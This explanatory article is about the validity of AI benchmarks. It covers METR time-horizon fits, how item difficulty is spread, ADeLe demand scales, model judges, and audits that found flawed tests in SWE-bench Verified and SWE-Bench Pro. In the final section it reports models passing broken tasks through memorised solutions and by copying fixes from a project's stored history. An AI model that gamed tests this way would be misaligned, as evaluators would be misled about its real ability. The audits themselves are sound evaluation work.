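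The relationship between human completion time and difficulty for models was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

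To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The flexible curve scored better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch barely changes recent horizons.

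Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), so METR's chart is a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But the straight line could flatten again or become steeper past the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours, and METR's November update includes tasks longer than that.

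Another weakness is that METR treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty that comes from few attempts, failed attempts and guessed times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
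| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

Failed attempts matter because people who fail might have needed much longer to succeed. Leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are.

The doubling time is more stable because a constant percentage error in task times cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the rate of growth stays the same. A percentage error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, METR's best contractors may have worked on its hardest tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short and mean that progress is faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but could not test it without more data.

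A reliable doubling time for the past doesn't determine how the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory to fit four growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and were similar for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### How should items be spread across difficulty levels?

A benchmark's average score depends on its mix of easy and hard items, and that mix can determine which model scores higher. In the following made-up example, model A is slightly better on easy items and model B is much better on hard ones.

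| | Easy items | Hard items | Score if 90% are easy | Score if 50% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| **Model B** | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

A leads by 1.5 points on one mix and B leads by 12.5 points on the other, even though the models are the same. A leads whenever more than six in seven items are easy.

This reversal could not happen under the one-parameter formula, because the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. The mix would change the size of the lead but not which model leads. Reversals occur only when models have different strengths, which is one reason to report scores for each tier as well as an average.

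#### Distance from a target mix

Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a set of points on a difficulty scale from 0 (the easiest item) to 1 (the hardest). They then compare these points with a target, the mix of difficulties that the benchmark's users care about.

They measure mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. Suppose a benchmark has five items, at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and the target is an even spread at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The three middle items would have to move by 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, and the other two would not move. The average over all five items is 0.18, so *W* is 0.18.

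The distance limits how misleading a comparison between two models can be. Let *D*_B be one model's lead over another on the benchmark, and *D*_T its lead on the target mix. Let *L* be the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the difficulty scale. Then:

|*D*_B − *D*_T| ≤ *L* × *W*

If the lead on the target mix is larger than *L* × *W*, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

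In the example of models A and B, easy items sit at 0 on the difficulty scale, hard items sit at 1, and the 50/50 mix is the target. B's lead goes from −5 points on easy items to +30 on hard ones, so *L* is 35 points if the lead changes steadily with difficulty. Turning the 90/10 mix into the 50/50 mix requires moving 40% of the items the full length of the scale, so *W* is 0.4. The theorem therefore limits the distortion to 35 × 0.4 = 14 points. The actual distortion is also 14 points, since B trails by 1.5 points on the 90/10 mix and leads by 12.5 on the 50/50 mix. Because B's true lead of 12.5 points is smaller than the 14-point limit, the theorem can't rule out a reversal.

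If the designers have no particular target in mind, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread. Their argument imagines two models whose average lead over the whole scale is *ρ*, but nobody knows at which difficulties the lead occurs. Write Δ(*z*) for the lead at difficulty *z* and μ for the spread of items. The worst case for a given spread is:

*V*(μ) = the smallest possible value of ∫Δ(*z*) dμ(*z*), given that ∫Δ(*z*) d*z* = *ρ*

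If the items are spread unevenly, the lead could be concentrated where there are few of them, and the benchmark would understate it. Sun and colleagues prove that *V* reaches its maximum, *ρ*, only when the spread is even.

The result depends on the scale, however. Items that are evenly spaced by estimated difficulty are usually not evenly spaced by failure rate. Each benchmark also gets its own scale from 0 to 1, so a benchmark with only easy items can still count as evenly spread.

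#### Gaps in the scale

An average distance can miss a hole in the middle of the scale. Sun and colleagues therefore also measure the largest gap between neighbouring items:

*G* = the largest value of *z*₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − *z*₍ⱼ₎

Here the *z*₍ⱼ₎ are the item difficulties in order, including the ends of the scale. In the five-item example, *G* is 0.7, the gap between 0.3 and 1. A developer monitoring training with that benchmark might see no change in the score even if the model had become much better at items between those two levels.

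The theorem about gaps concerns an improvement of at least some fixed size across a band of width *w*:

- If *w* ≤ *G*, the band could lie entirely inside the gap. In the worst case, no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many times the model repeats the benchmark.
- If *w* > *G*, at least one item must lie inside the band. With enough repeated runs, the chance of detecting the improvement approaches 100%.

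Repeating a benchmark can reduce random noise, but only a new item can fill a gap.

#### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 widely used benchmarks, using an even spread as the target. Ten had a distance of at least 0.10, which the researchers considered large, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
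|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | **0.178** | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | **0.164** | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | **0.148** | **0.165** |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | **0.217** |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | **0.179** |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was the only benchmark above the threshold on both measures. Large benchmarks rarely had big gaps, but many had lopsided mixes. ZebraLogic had the smallest gap.

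The small competition benchmarks have gaps partly because they have so few items. If 30 items fell at random along the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.14. AIME's largest gap was 0.179 in 2024, 0.158 in 2025 and 0.119 in 2026, so its problems are spread about as evenly as randomly placed ones would be. These gaps are still a problem for a developer who wants to track progress with only 30 items. HumanEval's gap is more surprising, since 164 items placed at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.035.

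To fill such gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, in which a language model rewrites existing items to reach a chosen difficulty:

1. BenchFill finds the largest gap and aims for its midpoint.
2. It picks four items with difficulties close to that target, and the language model writes four variations of each.
3. The reference models attempt the new items, and their results show how difficult each one is.
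4. The best candidates become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds.
5. Human experts check the final item before adding it to the benchmark.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%. Three perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The team also expanded the three AIME sets from 30 items each to between 50 and 53. These results show that the new items had the intended difficulty for the reference models, but not that they test the same skills as the originals.

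#### When an uneven spread is better

Designers often know which difficulties matter, and an even spread is a sensible default when they don't. If a company wants a model to answer customer questions and 90% of them are routine, a benchmark with 90% easy items gives the best estimate of how often the model will succeed. In that case, the 90/10 mix in the example is the right one and model A is the better choice, as long as all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes on hard questions are much more serious, the company should give those questions more weight.

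A benchmark for ranking the strongest models should have most of its items close in difficulty to those models' ability. In the one-parameter model, the information an item provides about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI model's chance of getting it right. This is 0.25 when ability and difficulty are equal, but only about 0.045 when the item is three units too easy, so it takes more than five items that easy to provide as much information as one well-matched item. This supports Islam and colleagues' decision to keep only hard questions.

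The same reasoning applies to a pass mark. If a developer needs to know whether a model can complete eight-hour tasks, most of the test's tasks should be around that length. A benchmark that tracks progress over several years needs a wider range, with many items that current models can't solve.

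## Do harder tiers test deeper reasoning?

Harder tiers sometimes test deeper reasoning, but their items may just be longer, less familiar or harder to guess. A solution's reasoning depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, where each step needs the result of the one before it.

The MMLU question about four balls and two boxes is shallow by this definition. A solver counts three separate cases and adds the results, which takes four steps, but the depth is only two because the three counts don't depend on each other. "Take 7, double it, subtract 5, square the result and give the last digit" also takes four steps, but its depth is four because each step uses the result of the one before.

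Most of the tier rules described earlier ignore this distinction. GAIA counts steps whether or not they depend on each other, and ZebraLogic counts possible arrangements. FLAME comes closer to making the distinction, since its instructions specify connected steps.

### Three ways to look harder without being deeper

An item can be harder simply because it contains more work. Suppose a model does any single addition correctly 95% of the time, and an item contains ten additions. If the item counts as correct only when all ten answers are right, the model's score is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 additions it falls to 8%, because there are more chances to make a mistake, even though the arithmetic is no harder. METR avoids this problem in its time horizons by not treating many separate short tasks as one long task.

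A model that does each step correctly 95% of the time and never catches a mistake will complete ten steps without error about 60% of the time, whether the steps are separate additions or a chain in which each depends on the last. A falling score therefore doesn't show whether a tier has become deeper or just longer. The intermediate answers are more informative, because a mistake in a chain usually spoils every answer after it, while a mistake in a list of separate additions spoils only one.

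A tier can be harder simply because guessing is less likely to succeed. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40% + 60% × 1/4 = 55% on average on questions with four options. Adding six wrong options to each question lowers its score to 46%, although the model knows just as much. Correcting for chance gives 40% in both cases, but the correction assumes blind guessing, and models can often rule out some of the options.

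**Familiarity.** Problems that a model saw in training look easier than they are. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a tier by reasoning and has also memorised the answers to a random half of the tier. It scores about 70%. On a new tier of the same depth with no leaked answers, it scores 40%, so the new tier looks much harder even though it doesn't require deeper reasoning.

### How ADeLe separates the demands of a task

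ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is the most thorough attempt so far to separate these effects. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) describes its 18 scales for rating what an item demands of whoever answers it.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
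| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality (how unfamiliar the item is); volume (how long it takes) |

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples. In a well-known psychology test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to predict where Sally will look for it. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

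The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can meet a level 2 demand, one in 100 a level 3 demand and one in 1,000 a level 4 demand. The team did not calibrate these proportions on real populations. On the volume scale, each level covers work that takes ten times as long as the level below. Level 2 work takes a competent person 1 to 10 minutes, and level 3 work takes 10 to 100 minutes.

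A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, on a scale from 0 to 100, so Zhou and colleagues give a four-option question a value of 75%.

The team used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales, producing 289,944 labels. The collection excludes tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer, as well as items on which two model judges disagreed, so it represents the kinds of task that are easiest to grade.

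#### Do people and the model agree on the labels?

Five of the researchers labelled 900 sampled items, 50 for each scale, with three people on each item. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on final labels. The index *r*_WG measures agreement. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their labels vary as much as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion, and 0.86 between their final labels and GPT-4o's. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.7.

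These figures aren't comparable with the much lower 0.208 for the German physicians' difficulty ratings. Krippendorff's alpha allows for raters who favour certain labels, while *r*_WG assumes that random raters would use all six levels equally often. If most labels fall in the middle of the scale, *r*_WG can be high even when raters barely distinguish between items. The human raters were also on the team that developed the rubrics, so they knew them unusually well.

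#### Reading off a model's ability

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of demand. At level 3, for instance, they include only items whose other demands are also 3 or lower, so that a different demand is less likely to explain a failure. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, though it can still fail some easier items.

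This resembles item response theory, but an item's difficulty comes from the rubrics rather than from other models' results. Researchers can therefore add new models without changing the ability scores of earlier ones, and can estimate a new item's difficulty before any model has tried it. A model's ability score also doesn't depend on the mix of items. Llama averaged 62% on the natural-science items. Repeating all the level 5 items 500 times would push that average below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

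Estimates are less certain for the strongest models. Some have abilities above 5, the top of the rubrics, and the collection has few items at that level. The fitted curve for these models extends beyond the data, as METR's sometimes does.

#### Predicting success on new items

If the scales capture what makes items hard, they should predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using only the 19 measures. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

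*ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, which co-led the research, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and is not the share of correct predictions. It also comes from items of the same kinds as the training items. On entirely new tasks, GPT-4o's figure was 0.852.

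The averages across all 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, show how much of the prediction comes from demands unrelated to reasoning.

| Test items | All 19 measures | Only volume, atypicality and unguessability |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The three measures in the last column closely match the three effects above, and on their own they predict much better than chance. But Zhou and colleagues found that removing them from the full set barely hurt the predictions, with the score falling from 0.84 to 0.83 on familiar tasks. Long, unfamiliar items tend to make other heavy demands too, so prediction alone can't show which demand caused a failure.

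### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

People have used high scores on some benchmarks to argue that language models can reason, and low scores on others to argue that they can't. ADeLe suggests that these benchmarks often measured different things. The table shows results for one fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that people have used to test reasoning. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems with an easy and a hard half.

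| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly at level 3, with some at 4 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Reasoning around level 3, with much more specialist knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4, with a few items at 5 |

The same model can therefore score above 90% or below 15% on "reasoning". Its estimated abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. These estimates explain why one OlymMATH score is higher than the other, but they don't explain the size of the scores as well. With abilities above 4, the model should solve more than half of the items at level 4, yet it solved only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard. This is probably because these problems make several heavy demands at once, while each ability is estimated from a separate curve.

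None of the 20 benchmarks in the main collection passed both of the team's tests of validity. The first test requires a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it is meant to measure, and the second requires its average demand on everything else to be below level 2. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient note.

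Zhou and colleagues also profiled several benchmarks that have easier and harder versions, or that designers built to be harder than an earlier benchmark.

| Harder version | What makes it harder |
|---|---|
| OlymMATH Hard | Mainly more reasoning, with slightly more volume and unfamiliarity |
| GPQA Diamond | More specialist knowledge; the reasoning demands are slightly lower than in the full GPQA |
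| RIMO-P (olympiad proofs) | More writing, comprehension and self-monitoring than in RIMO-N, which asks for numbers, plus a different grading method |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mainly longer and less familiar tasks |

Only OlymMATH's harder tier is mainly a harder test of reasoning. GPQA Diamond is the clearest counterexample to the idea that harder tiers test deeper reasoning, because companies often cite it as evidence of reasoning even though a model could improve on it by learning more chemistry.

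### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzles of adjustable size seem to offer a cleaner test, since a designer can make them harder without requiring any new knowledge. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, used four such puzzles to compare reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. For example, it compared DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, with V3.

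On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the reasoning models had only delayed the collapse and had the same fundamental limitations as the ordinary ones.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of *N* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. The following figures are for an imaginary model that has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, however many discs there are.

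| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

The imaginary model's score collapses between 8 and 12 discs, though its skill at each move stays the same. A fall to zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has reached a limit on the kind of reasoning it can do.

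A reply that appeared the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two other problems. Models can produce only a limited amount of text, and the longest solutions could exceed that limit. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, so even a perfect model would have failed them. (One of the reply's authors credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles but doesn't affect the others. The output limit explains failures on the largest puzzles better than it explains the point at which scores began to fall. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 10 discs needs about 10,000 tokens, and one for 15 discs needs more than 300,000.

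Zhou and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the collapse is the normal decline in success as volume increases. They labelled Apple's puzzles with the ADeLe scales and found that the reasoning demands stayed around levels 2 to 4, while volume varied widely.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the volume scale measures time, and a long chain of dependent steps takes time, as does a long list of independent ones. Whether the Tower of Hanoi is deep depends on how the solver approaches it. With 10 discs, someone who works out each move from the current position must take 1,023 dependent steps. But a formula can give any move directly from its number, which makes the moves independent for someone who uses it. A short program can print the whole solution. Asking a model for that program would test whether it understands the method, while asking for every move tests whether it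 can carry out the method without error. The reply recommends separating the two.

Apple's results suggest that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out very long procedures. That matters in practice, but it doesn't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. METR's results on long software tasks show that models have improved greatly since then, although such tasks let a model run programs and check its work.

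Newer models still do worse when tasks combine more kinds of knowledge. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about one to four scientific fields, distinguishing the number of fields (breadth) from how much they depend on each other (depth). On problems with definite answers, the average success rate of six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fell from 38.7% with one field to 27.1% with four. The paper calls this a reasoning collapse, though the rate stayed far above zero. Nearly all of the drop came with the second field, and adding more fields hardly changed the rate. Because the comparison varies breadth, it is weak evidence about longer chains of reasoning.

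### What must a designer hold constant?

To claim that a higher tier tests deeper reasoning, a designer has to increase the number of dependent steps while keeping the following the same:

- the total number of steps and the length of the answer
- the difficulty of each step on its own
- the knowledge required
- the answer format, including the number of options
- how likely the items are to resemble training data
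- the grading rule, the tools available and the output limit

The designer should also check that every item has a solution.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Each item below has ten additions, and the model must report all ten results. In a chain, each addition starts from the previous result. In every version, the model keeps only the last two digits of each result so that the numbers stay small.

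| Arrangement | Depth | Expected score if depth has no extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate additions | 1 | 60% |
| Five chains of two | 2 | 60% |
| Two chains of five | 5 | 60% |
| One chain of ten | 10 | 60% |

The expected scores again assume that the model does each addition correctly 95% of the time. If it scores about 60% on every version, its failures come from the number of steps. If it scores 60% on the separate additions but 40% on the single chain, the 20-point drop comes from depth.

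Few real problems are this easy to rearrange. For example, nobody can split an olympiad proof into ten independent steps and keep the same problem. For such material, a designer can label the demands of many items and compare those that differ in reasoning but match on everything else. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend writing new items at the missing levels of reasoning while holding the extraneous demands constant. They found only a few items in their collection that demand level 4 or 5 reasoning without also demanding a lot of something else.

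## What can automatic grading check, and what does it miss?

An automatic grader scores answers by a fixed procedure, without a person reading them. This makes it fast and cheap, and a simple one always gives identical answers the same score. But an automatic grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and how likely each error is depends on what the grader compares.

### Six kinds of grader

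The table lists the main kinds, roughly in order of the complexity of the work they can check.

| Grader | What a pass guarantees | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice letter | The model picked the option in the key | A lucky guess |
| Exact or symbolic match | The final answer equals the key | Faulty reasoning that reached the right answer |
| Submitted program | The program returns the right answer in time | An unproved pattern that happens to hold |
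| Unit tests | The code works in the tested cases | Mistakes in any other case |
| Final state of a simulated environment | The checked records are right at the end | What the agent did along the way |
| Formal proof checker | The proof of the formal statement is valid | A formal statement that differs from the original problem |

The question about putting four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes illustrates most of these methods. The grader checks for the letter D in the multiple-choice form, and for the number 8 when the options are removed. An exact match compares characters, so "eight" fails unless the program first converts words to numbers. A symbolic match uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, so it would also accept 2³.

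According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model answers each problem by writing a short Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the answer. The function has 30 seconds to run, and the model gets one point for a correct result and none otherwise. For the balls, the function could list all 16 ways to fill two labelled boxes and count each mirror-image pair once. This format works for answers that are too long to write out, but a correct function that takes a minute to run scores zero.

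Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the arrangements for *n* balls, and the only test uses four. The right formula, 2^(*n* − 1), and the wrong formula, 2*n*, both give 8, so either would pass. A second test with five balls would expose the mistake, because the right answer is 16 and the wrong formula gives 10.

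Some tasks require changing a record instead of producing text. If an agent has to move a customer's flight to Tuesday in a simulated booking system, a program can compare the final database with the expected one. The agent can use any method, including one the designers didn't think of. But the comparison doesn't show whether the agent quoted the customer the wrong price, and if it covers only that booking, it also misses unwanted changes to other bookings.

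Formal proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of correctness. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps before it. But someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. For example, if the original problem allows a box to be empty but the translation doesn't, Lean could accept a proof of the wrong answer.

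### When matching an answer takes judgment

Mathematical answers often have many equivalent forms, so some benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, came with its own model judge, Omni-Judge. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cleaned-up version, Omni-MATH-2, with 4,181 problems that have exact answers. The paper then used both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini to grade the same answers from five models.

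| Model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first, although its answers were identical. The effect was larger on harder problems. For Gemini, the gap between the judges' scores grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 points on the hardest.

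To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded problems with errors in the dataset, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. This rate applies only to disagreements. The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, which the mathematicians did not check, and they could both be wrong on some of those.

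Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes came from failing to recognise equivalent answers. In a problem about the height of a cone, the answer key gives 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. Omni-Judge marked this wrong, though algebra software could have shown that the two are equal. In a harder case, the key is the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, while GPT-5 gave *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. Both give 7 when *n* is 4, but showing that they agree for every *n* takes a proof. GPT-5 mini correctly accepted the answer.

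A better judge doesn't help if the problem is unsuited to matching. Ballon and colleagues set aside 247 problems, including 115 that ask for a proof and 54 that ask for an estimate. In one of the estimation problems, GPT-5 answered 143,498 when the exact value was 130,348. The contest's formula gives 25 points for an exact answer and would have given this one about 18, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong. Other problems had lost a necessary diagram. In 28 cases, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing information, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect.

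### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench grades a model by running its code instead of comparing its answer with a key. The 2023 version took problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's bug report or feature request. The project's developers had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new tests. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, called a patch.

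Two sets of tests then decide the score:

| Tests | Result on the original code | Result required after the model's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Pass |
| Pass-to-pass (regression tests) | Pass | Pass |

SWE-bench uses two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see, to grade its patch for a software issue. The first set checks that the patch resolves the issue, and the second checks that it hasn't broken anything that used to work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch must pass both sets. A patch that passes only some of the tests gets no credit.

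Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the regression tests come only from the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

A more basic problem is that SWE-bench judges every possible fix with tests the developers wrote to confirm their own. Some tests therefore reject good solutions, and some issues are too vague for anyone to know what the tests require. To remove such cases, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each. They kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

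The resulting benchmark was cleaner and consisted mostly of small repairs. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Over the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 items that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

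| Flaw | Share of the 138 items |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |
| **Any serious flaw** | **59.4%** |

One example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagrams to show the data types that programmers have written into their code. The developers' fix happened to include a new function named get_annotation, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams with a differently named function fails because the test file can't load.

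OpenAI's example of wide tests comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The task description says that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) misses a root at zero. But the original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose to audit items that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 82 items, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not cover 362 items. Even this share exceeds Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They reviewed 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems could solve, found 14 invalid and extrapolated from there.

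If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed items, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so 80.9% would already be close to the limit. But models did pass some of them, which OpenAI attributes to contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly mentioned in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

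OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every item, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorised:

- **GPT-5.2** reproduced the developers' exact fix from a fragment of the description.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** gave details of the description and the fix when the prompt contained only the item's ID.

GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the items, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. Contamination also makes narrow tests more harmful, because a model that has memorised the name get_annotation can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

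OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, chosen to be longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Each task comes with a list of requirements that includes details of the original solution, to reduce the problem of narrow tests.

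On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a new audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by reading the project's code and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

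The tasks had four main kinds of flaw:

- **Overly strict tests** require details that the instructions don't specify.
- **Underspecified instructions** leave out something that the tests check.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so incomplete work passes.
- **Misleading instructions** point to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test requires two.

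The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a strict test than a lenient one.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned about lenient tests the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. It reports an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one would pass. A test in another task requires a wrong answer. It checks whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false".

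Models can sometimes pass a broken task. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers labelled 249 tasks as broken, leaving 482 others, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the tasks they labelled broken. Lenient tests probably account for some of these passes, and memorised solutions or good guesses about missing details could account for others. Some models had also copied fixes from a project's stored history.

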